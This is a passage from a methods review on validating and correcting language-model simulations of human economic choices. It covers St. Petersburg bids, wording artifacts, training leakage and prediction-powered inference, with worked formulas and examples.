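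Huang and colleagues then stopped the game after 20 flips, with a top prize of $1,048,576. The original game goes past 20 flips only about once in a million plays, so the change should hardly matter to a person. For someone with $10,000 and a logarithmic value curve, it lowers the value of the game by about a cent. But it also makes the average payoff finite, at $21, and 26 of the 28 models fell into the category for bids of exactly that amount, which also includes any infinite or impossible bids.

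The median bid for the original game was $10, so at least eleven of these models must have bid $10 or less. They then bid about twice as much for a game that never pays more and occasionally pays less. No value curve on which more money is better can produce both bids. Caution doesn't explain them either, since a cautious model would have bid less than $21 for the second game. The models seem to have bid the average payoff when it was finite and a conventional small sum when it wasn't.

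Three other changes gave more mixed results:

- **Wealth.** When the prompt gave the player $100 or $10,000, only 5 models raised their bids moderately with wealth. Another 13 went to an extreme, such as offering everything the player had.
- **Repetition.** With $10,000 and 100 plays at the same price, nobody can pay more than $100 a play, and 13 models bid exactly $100.
- **Occupation.** The models answered as a fruit and vegetable sorter, a nurse and a computer manager, whose average pay ranges from $37,007 to $235,283. Bids rose steadily with pay in only 6 models.

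The occupation result is the least damaging, because on a logarithmic curve each doubling of wealth raises the bid by only about a dollar. A model that rounds to $10 or $20 could follow the curve and still give every occupation the same bid. Huang and colleagues would not count those answers as human-like, because they require the bids to rise at each step. The repetition test also changes both the number of plays and the player's money, since its one-play comparison gave the player only $100.

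Telling the models to imagine being human helped a little, raising the number of human-like patterns at temperature 0 from 13 to 27 out of 112 (28 models times four kinds of change). Post-training did even less to produce the human pattern. In three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models, it lowered about half of the bids, but human-like patterns rose only from 2 to 5 of 42 at temperature 0 and fell from 3 to 1 at temperature 0.7. This is roughly what one would expect if post-training taught the models caution but not how it should depend on the situation.

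Huang and colleagues took their idea of the human pattern from earlier research instead of asking people the same questions. A new study could fix this by giving people and models matching tasks, as *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) did. In that study, each respondent studied information about a situation, judged how risky it was, and then made a decision. It would also help to disguise the St. Petersburg game, for example as a story about prospecting for oil with the same odds and prizes but no coin. This would give a model fewer cues for recalling the famous answer.

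### Changing words that should not matter

An artifact is easiest to spot when the model responds to something that no person could notice. The current version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) tests four recent open-weight models. One question offers flight A, at $200 and 5 hours, or flight B, at $350 and 2 hours. When Mohammadi added four invisible characters after the question, the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight rose from 44% to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered this probability for Gemma 4 12B from 92% to 59%.

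Rewording a question usually changes several things at once, and their effects depend on one another. Mohammadi divides the total effect among these changes using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each change's share is its average effect when the changes are added one at a time, in every possible order.

A simple example based on Mohammadi's results for Muse Glimmer uses two changes. The first raises the price of flight A by $150. The second makes ten harmless edits together, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at". Effects are in log-odds, and a positive number means a shift towards flight A.

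| Order | Effect of the price rise | Effect of the ten edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise first | −3.25 | +1.25 | −2.00 |
| Edits first | −2.50 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.88 | +0.88 | −2.00 |

The price matters more than the wording in this example, but not always. Mohammadi attributed a share of the effect to each edit and added up the absolute values of the shares. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten edits together had a larger effect than the price change in half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change had the larger effect in three quarters of the questions.

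A second version of the audit replaces every word with an underscore and restores them in 1,000 random orders. With Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times in the flight question above received only 11% of the credit, and the most influential piece was the letter B in the answer instruction. Across the four models and three kinds of product, the attributes' median share of the credit ranged from under 10% to 40%.

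Much of the credit in these percentages goes to words that turn a row of underscores into a question, so a share of 11% doesn't mean that the flights explain only 11% of the choice. Removing any one price or travel time from the complete question shifted Muse Glimmer's answer by 1.5 to 2.3 log-odds, which is a large effect. When one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, every model chose it with a probability above 90%. The share also depends on how the audit divides up the prompt. For Qwen, it was 19% when every word was treated separately and 65% when all the words other than the prices and times were treated as one piece. There is no human figure to compare these shares with.

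The audit is more useful for testing a supposed human bias. Shops write "only $200" to make a price seem low, and adding "only" to the original question made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Mohammadi then repeated the test in all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. The word "only" raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 wordings, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. A researcher who tried just one wording could have reported a human-like framing effect, the opposite effect or none at all.

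To count as a human bias, an effect should keep its direction when the wording changes, and people should show it too. Consistency across wordings isn't enough because a stable effect can go in the wrong direction. The word "only" made both Gemma models less likely to choose the cheaper flight in nearly every wording.

Adding "You are a consumer" to the prompt lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 92% to 56%, although the sentence doesn't specify the person's income or tastes. Researchers who compared a wealthy persona with no persona would mistakenly attribute some of the effect of adding a persona to wealth. It is better to compare two personas that differ only in income.

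The audit varies each flight price between only two levels, so the results can't show whether the wording changes curvature. If an edit weakened the effects of all prices by the same proportion, it would lower the slope of a fitted curve but leave ρ unchanged. To test for a change in curvature, a researcher would need at least three prices and a separate estimate of ρ for each wording. An audit of ten edits and a price change takes 2,048 prompts per question, but six formatting edits take only 64, which is few enough to run on a sample of the questions.

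### Using answers that were unpublished during training

The most direct way to exclude recall is to use human answers that were not public when developers trained the model, as in the life-story survey. How much recall this excludes depends on what is new. A new survey of familiar questions rules out memory of that survey's results. New numbers in a familiar problem rule out memory of a particular answer, but not of a rule such as calculating the average payoff. Only a new kind of problem makes the learned rule hard to apply. Shapira and colleagues, for example, used single-round games with freshly generated payoffs, but they point out that training data contain many discussions of games with the same structure. That may be why post-trained models did well on these games.

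A researcher can estimate how much a model relies on recalling published answers by asking people and the model two equally difficult sets of questions, one with published human answers and one without. If the model matches people much better on the published set, recall is the likely cause. If it matches them equally well on both, the match comes from something more general, which could be either weighing options as people do or applying a textbook rule. The researcher also needs to know when the model's training data end and to keep the new answers private until the test is over.

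### When different models agree

Agreement between models can't replace human data. Even if ten models from different companies give the same ρ, the human value may be different.

More capable models tend to have similar values, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. They compared the fitted values of each pair of models for 500 outcomes, and found that similarity rose with the models' MMLU scores, including across different model families. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and found that values within these groups varied less as scores rose.

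If they are right about the training text, the models resemble newspapers that all rely on the same wire report. Ten papers carrying a story are no more reliable than the report, and any mistake in it will appear in all ten. The statistics work in the same way. Suppose each of k models misses the human value by a random error, all the errors have the same variance, and any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error, as a multiple of the variance for one model, is

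r + (1 − r) / k

If 20 models have the same error variance and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, averaging their answers leaves 81% of that variance, so the 20 models are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. If the correlation is 0, averaging leaves 5%, and all 20 count. Nobody can calculate this correlation without human answers, because two models may give similar answers when both are right.

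There is already evidence that models share errors. All eight models in the Global Preference Survey simulation overstated how much more altruistic women are than men, so averaging their answers would not have removed the error. In the St. Petersburg study, models from nine companies bid the average payoff of the shortened game. The instruction-swapping experiment by Itzhak and colleagues shows that models with the same initial training tend to have the same biases even after different post-training.

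The models could also have learned something true about people from their shared training text. If so, the models' answers should become more like human answers as they become more like one another, but Mazeika and colleagues did not have the human data to check this. Disagreement between models is easier to interpret, because if two models give clearly different curves for the same population, at least one curve is wrong.

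### Which pattern points to which source

| Pattern in the answers | Likeliest source | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the human answer to a famous problem, but the average payoff when the numbers change | Recall or a conventional small number, followed by arithmetic | A prompt that invites calculation |
| The model takes a similar proportion off every gamble, however widely the payoffs vary | A learned habit of caution | Payoffs that vary too little to show curvature |
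| A consistent curve appears only after post-training | Post-training | A tendency from earlier training that the base model can't express in this format |
| An effect changes direction when synonyms or blank lines change | The wording of the prompt | Very little, if the model's probabilities are exact |
| The choice follows the label or position when the options swap places | An order effect | Near-indifference between the options |
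| The model matches people well on published answers and badly on new ones | Recall | Harder questions in the new set |
| Many models agree with one another but not with people | Shared training data or similar post-training | A human survey with an unusual sample or wording |
| Answers change as people's do across new numbers, new wordings and unpublished questions | Valuations learned from people | A textbook rule that also describes people well |

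Some patterns remain ambiguous after all these tests. A logarithmic curve that is stable across wordings and present in the base model could reflect how people value money, how economists write about it, or how the model compares numbers. A low bid in the original St. Petersburg game fits all three explanations. When exchange rates between lives move closer to 1 after the model reasons, the reasoning may have corrected a careless association, or it may have led the model to the approved answer, which is to treat people equally. Agreement between models is also ambiguous until someone asks people the same questions.

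## Combining simulated and human answers

When people have answered some of the same questions as the model, a researcher can use their answers both to check the simulated answers and to correct them, combining the two into a single estimate. How much human data a study needs depends on whether the model is used to help design a survey, to make estimates from a human sample more precise, or to replace human respondents entirely.

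### What each use requires

Horton and colleagues recommend trying out a survey on a model before giving it to people. This use requires the least evidence that the model is accurate, because the human survey will show whether it was right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "simulate-then-validate".

A bad simulation can still waste money. If the model starts choosing cash over a car at $3,000 but people do so at $8,000, a survey that mostly offers sums near $3,000 will reveal little about where people switch. Models also tend to exaggerate the effects found in human experiments. If the true effect is half the simulated one, the survey will need about four times as many respondents to detect it. A short human pilot would help catch both problems.

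To use a model to make estimates from a human sample more precise, the researcher needs human and model answers to the same randomly chosen questions. The model can be badly wrong, because the human answers measure its error.

Replacing people with models is much harder to justify. Researchers usually argue that a model that matched people in one experiment will match them in a similar one, which is more plausible if the model passes the tests for artifacts. But Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Errors can also differ between attributes. GPT-5.4's direct answers overvalued a longer life and undervalued avoiding hardship, so correcting either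 valuation by the error in the other would have made it less accurate.

### Two conditions for model-generated data

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set two conditions that apply to simulated respondents. First, the model's performance must not be inflated by its having seen the researcher's data during training (training leakage). Second, the researcher must collect real measurements for a random sample of the items and use them to correct the model's errors.

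Leakage is common and hard to prevent with instructions. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. It is safer to use an open-weight model released before the human answers existed.

The second condition applies even to accurate models, because small errors can distort an estimate if they vary with the quantity under study. Suppose a model overstates the share of people who would take a job by 5 percentage points at every salary. A linear regression would still give the right effect of salary. If the model is instead right at $20,000 but 5 points too high at $100,000, its average error is smaller, but the estimated effect of salary is wrong. An error that grows unevenly with salary would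 also change the estimated curvature.

### Correcting the model's answers

Prediction-powered inference uses the human answers to remove the model's average error:

1. Draw a large random set of N questions and collect the model's answers.
2. Draw n more questions in the same way, and collect answers from both people and the model.
3. On these n shared questions, subtract the average human answer from the average model answer. The result estimates the model's error.
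4. Subtract this error from the model's average on the N questions.

As a formula, this is

estimate = F_N − (F_n − Y_n)

where F_N is the model's average on the large set, F_n is its average on the shared questions, and Y_n is the human average on the shared questions. Ludwig and colleagues correct regression coefficients in the same way. Their printed formula adds the error, but they define the error as the model's answer minus the human one, so it has to be subtracted, as their text says.

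If the model is a poor guide to people, this correction can be noisier than the human average alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

estimate = Y_n + λ(F_N − F_n)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model's answers. A fixed λ introduces no bias because F_N and F_n have the same expected value.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the weighted estimate:

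variance = σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_F²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, F)/n

Here σ_Y² and σ_F² are the variances of individual human and model answers, and Cov(Y, F) is the covariance between the two on the same question. The first term is the variance of the human average alone. The second is noise that the model adds, and the third is the noise it removes by moving with the human answers. The variance is lowest when

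λ = Cov(Y, F) / (σ_F²(1 + n/N))

Putting this value into the variance formula gives

variance = (σ_Y²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

where r is the correlation between human and model answers. (Chen and colleagues write it as ρ, which stands for curvature in the power family.) With unlimited model answers, N/(n + N) approaches 1, and the variance is 1 − r² times that of the human sample alone.

All of this assumes that both sets of questions are random samples from the same pool. If people answer only the close pairs, the model's error on those pairs may not match its error on the rest. A researcher can choose close pairs more often, as long as every pair has a known chance of selection and the analysis weights the answers accordingly. The respondents also need to represent the target population, because the correction moves the estimate towards the views of whoever answered.

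When people answer a random n questions from a fixed list of N, *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) gives a variance of (1 − n/N)(1 − r²)S²/n, where S² is the variance of the human answers across the list. This variance falls to zero when people have answered every question, but only if each human answer averages over enough people to make individual noise negligible.

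### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people choose a longer life over a richer one across a large pool of story pairs. The model answers 10,000 pairs and chooses the longer life in 70% of them. The model and people both answer another 500 pairs, with a different person answering each pair. People choose the longer life in 56% of these and the model in 72%, so the model's estimated error is 16 percentage points.

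If the correlation between human and model answers is 0.33, the best weight is 0.34.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 0.5 |
| People alone | 56% | 2.2 |
| Plain correction (λ = 1) | 54% | 2.5 |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.34) | 55.3% | 2.1 |

The model's answers look by far the most precise, but their standard error doesn't include their 16-point error. The plain correction removes that error but is less precise than using people alone. The weighted correction is as precise as asking about 558 people instead of 500. With unlimited model answers, a correlation of 0.33, which GPT-5.4's direct answers had in the life-story experiment, would add as much precision as about 12% more respondents (561 instead of 500), since 1/(1 − 0.33²) is 1.12.

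Averaging several of the model's answers to each question would help a little by removing noise. Given how consistently GPT-5.4 answered repeated questions, this would raise the correlation to about 0.36 and the gain to about 15%.

Even a perfect model of the average person would not help much more. Two people's choices on the same pair of life stories have a correlation of 0.22, so differences between the pairs account for only 22% of the variation in choices. A model that exactly predicted the share of people who prefer each story would increase the effective sample by about 28%. To do better, it would have to predict how individuals differ. The correlation between a person's own repeated answers is 0.49, so a model that exactly predicted each individual's chance of choosing each story could roughly double the effective sample.

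The model's prompt also has to vary across people or questions. If everyone answers the same question and the model always gets the same prompt, its answers can't predict who will choose which option. Their correlation with the human answers is then zero, and extra model answers don't improve the estimate.

### Why the gain for curvature may differ

The 12% applies to an average choice share. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Free Lunch* that the same reasoning extends to other parameters, but for each one, the correlation that matters is between the contributions that human and model answers make to its estimate.

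Estimates of curvature depend on differences between answers. Suppose people rate jobs paying $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of salary adds the same amount to the rating, so the researcher measures the departure from a logarithm by comparing the two increases. A model could predict individual ratings well by identifying who tends to give high ratings. But that tendency cancels out when the researcher subtracts one of a person's ratings from another, so the model might still be unable to predict how each person responds to salary.

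Chen and colleagues make the same point about before-and-after measurements, where the correlation between changes can be much higher or lower than the correlation between levels. If the relevant correlation for curvature were 0.1, using the model would help only as much as recruiting 1% more respondents. If it were 0.6, using the model would help as much as recruiting 56% more. Researchers can't infer this correlation from the correlation between choices, so they have to estimate it from a pilot in which people and the model answer questions at several quantities.

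A model with the wrong curvature can still be useful if its answers correlate with people's. The weight λ already accounts for answers that are too extreme by a constant factor. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, linearly rescaling the answers using data from related tasks gives no further improvement. A more flexible adjustment can help when the relationship between the model's answers and people's is curved. For example, the model might give choice probabilities of 1%, 10%, 90% and 99% where the human shares are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A researcher could learn this pattern from human answers about other goods, use it to adjust the model's probabilities, and then correct the remaining error using human answers about the good in question.

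### More simulated answers can make the result worse

Without a correction, a larger simulation gives a narrower confidence interval around the wrong curve. In the Nanjing lotteries, the estimated ρ was 0.13 for people and 0.36 for GPT-4o. If 100 simulated answers gave a standard error of 0.2, and the error shrank with the square root of the sample size, as it does for independent answers, then 10,000 answers would give a standard error of 0.02, but the estimate would still be centered near 0.36.

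| Simulated answers | 95% interval for ρ | Contains the human estimate of 0.13? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.03 to 0.75 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.48 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.32 to 0.40 | No |

The small simulation's interval is wide enough to include the human value. Larger simulations produce increasingly narrow intervals that exclude it, because the interval measures only how much the model's answers vary.

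Ludwig and colleagues demonstrate the problem using Congressional bills whose topics trained people had already labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had models label them all, and used the human labels for 250 of them to correct the results. Most of the uncorrected regression estimates were substantially biased, and many of their 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and results were similar with only 125 human labels.

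The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. That advantage may be much smaller for value curves, because trained readers can mostly agree on the topic of a bill, while people disagree about which life they would prefer.

Correction also makes it harder to get a preferred result by trying different prompts. When Ludwig and colleagues used five models and nine prompts to label financial headlines, the estimated relationship between good or bad news and share prices varied in size and even in sign. After correction, the estimates all target the same human quantity, so a poor choice of model or prompt should mainly make the estimate less precise.

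### A heating survey with a standard choice model

Wang's heating study combines a language model with a standard choice model, but in a more limited way than prediction-powered inference. In each of three experiments, 561 people in the UK made six choices, each among three options. The experiments covered heating technology, home insulation and other retrofits, and ownership of the heating system. The language models had to predict the sixth choice in each experiment.

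DeepSeek-R1 needed to see the same person's first five choices to reach its average accuracy of 77%. With no personal information except the age and size of the home, it scored 47%, compared with 33% for random guessing. A mixed logit, which lets the weights differ between people, scored 60%. The other language models scored at most 51%.

Wang used the mixed logit to decide what to include in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 reached 72% accuracy when the prompt contained people's earlier choices, attitudes and demographics. Removing the details that had no statistically significant effect in the mixed logit raised this to 74%, still below the 77% it reached with earlier choices alone. The same change raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 38% to 45% but lowered Mistral's from 44% to 42%.

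This procedure does not correct the simulated answers. Every simulated distribution of choices differed significantly from the real one, and the models chose gas boilers and homes without a retrofit less often than real respondents did. Wang suggests that the models were giving socially desirable answers. An estimate of a heat pump's value based on these choices would probably have been too high, even though the individual predictions were good.

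The study suggests a way to shorten a survey. Everyone could answer five questions, and a random subset could answer a sixth. The model would predict the sixth answer for everyone, and researchers would use the subset's actual answers to correct the predictions. Before relying on a language model for this, a researcher should test whether it predicts better than a mixed logit using the same five choices, or than a simple rule that each person repeats their most common choice.

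### When to pay for people instead

With unlimited model answers, the simulation is worth n × r²/(1 − r²) extra respondents. For a survey of 200 people and a correlation of 0.33, that is about 24. If each respondent costs $3, the saving is about $73, which would hardly pay for writing and checking the prompts. Abdel Haq and colleagues analysed 29,748 choices, and the median respondent spent 2.2 minutes on each. In a survey of that size, the same 12% gain would save about 3,600 choices, or roughly 130 hours of respondents' time.

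In very small samples, adding the model can reduce precision, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few human answers. *PPI++* presents its weighted estimate as never worse than using the human data alone, but Mani and colleagues show that this holds only in large samples. For normally distributed data, adding the model helps only if the correlation between its answers and the human answers exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human answers. A correlation of 0.33 needs at least 12 human answers, and a correlation of 0.1 needs at least 103. For yes-or-no choices, these numbers are only rough guides.

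Using the same human answers to estimate both λ and the average also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. One solution is to split the sample in half, estimate λ on each half, and apply each estimate to the other half. This roughly doubles the minimum sample sizes, to 23 and 205.

A researcher should also ask how many human answers it would take to build an equally good predictor without a language model. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) calls this number the equivalent sample size. If a regression fitted to 200 human answers predicts new choices as well as the language model does, the researcher may do better to collect those answers, which can also be used to estimate the value curve directly.

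Better questions may help more than either. In a linear regression, doubling the spread of the explanatory variable halves the standard error of its slope, as would quadrupling the number of respondents. In the life-story experiment, letting each story's income vary fourfold instead of twofold would double the spread of log income. This would improve the estimate far more than a 12% larger sample would, as long as the choices did not become too one-sided.
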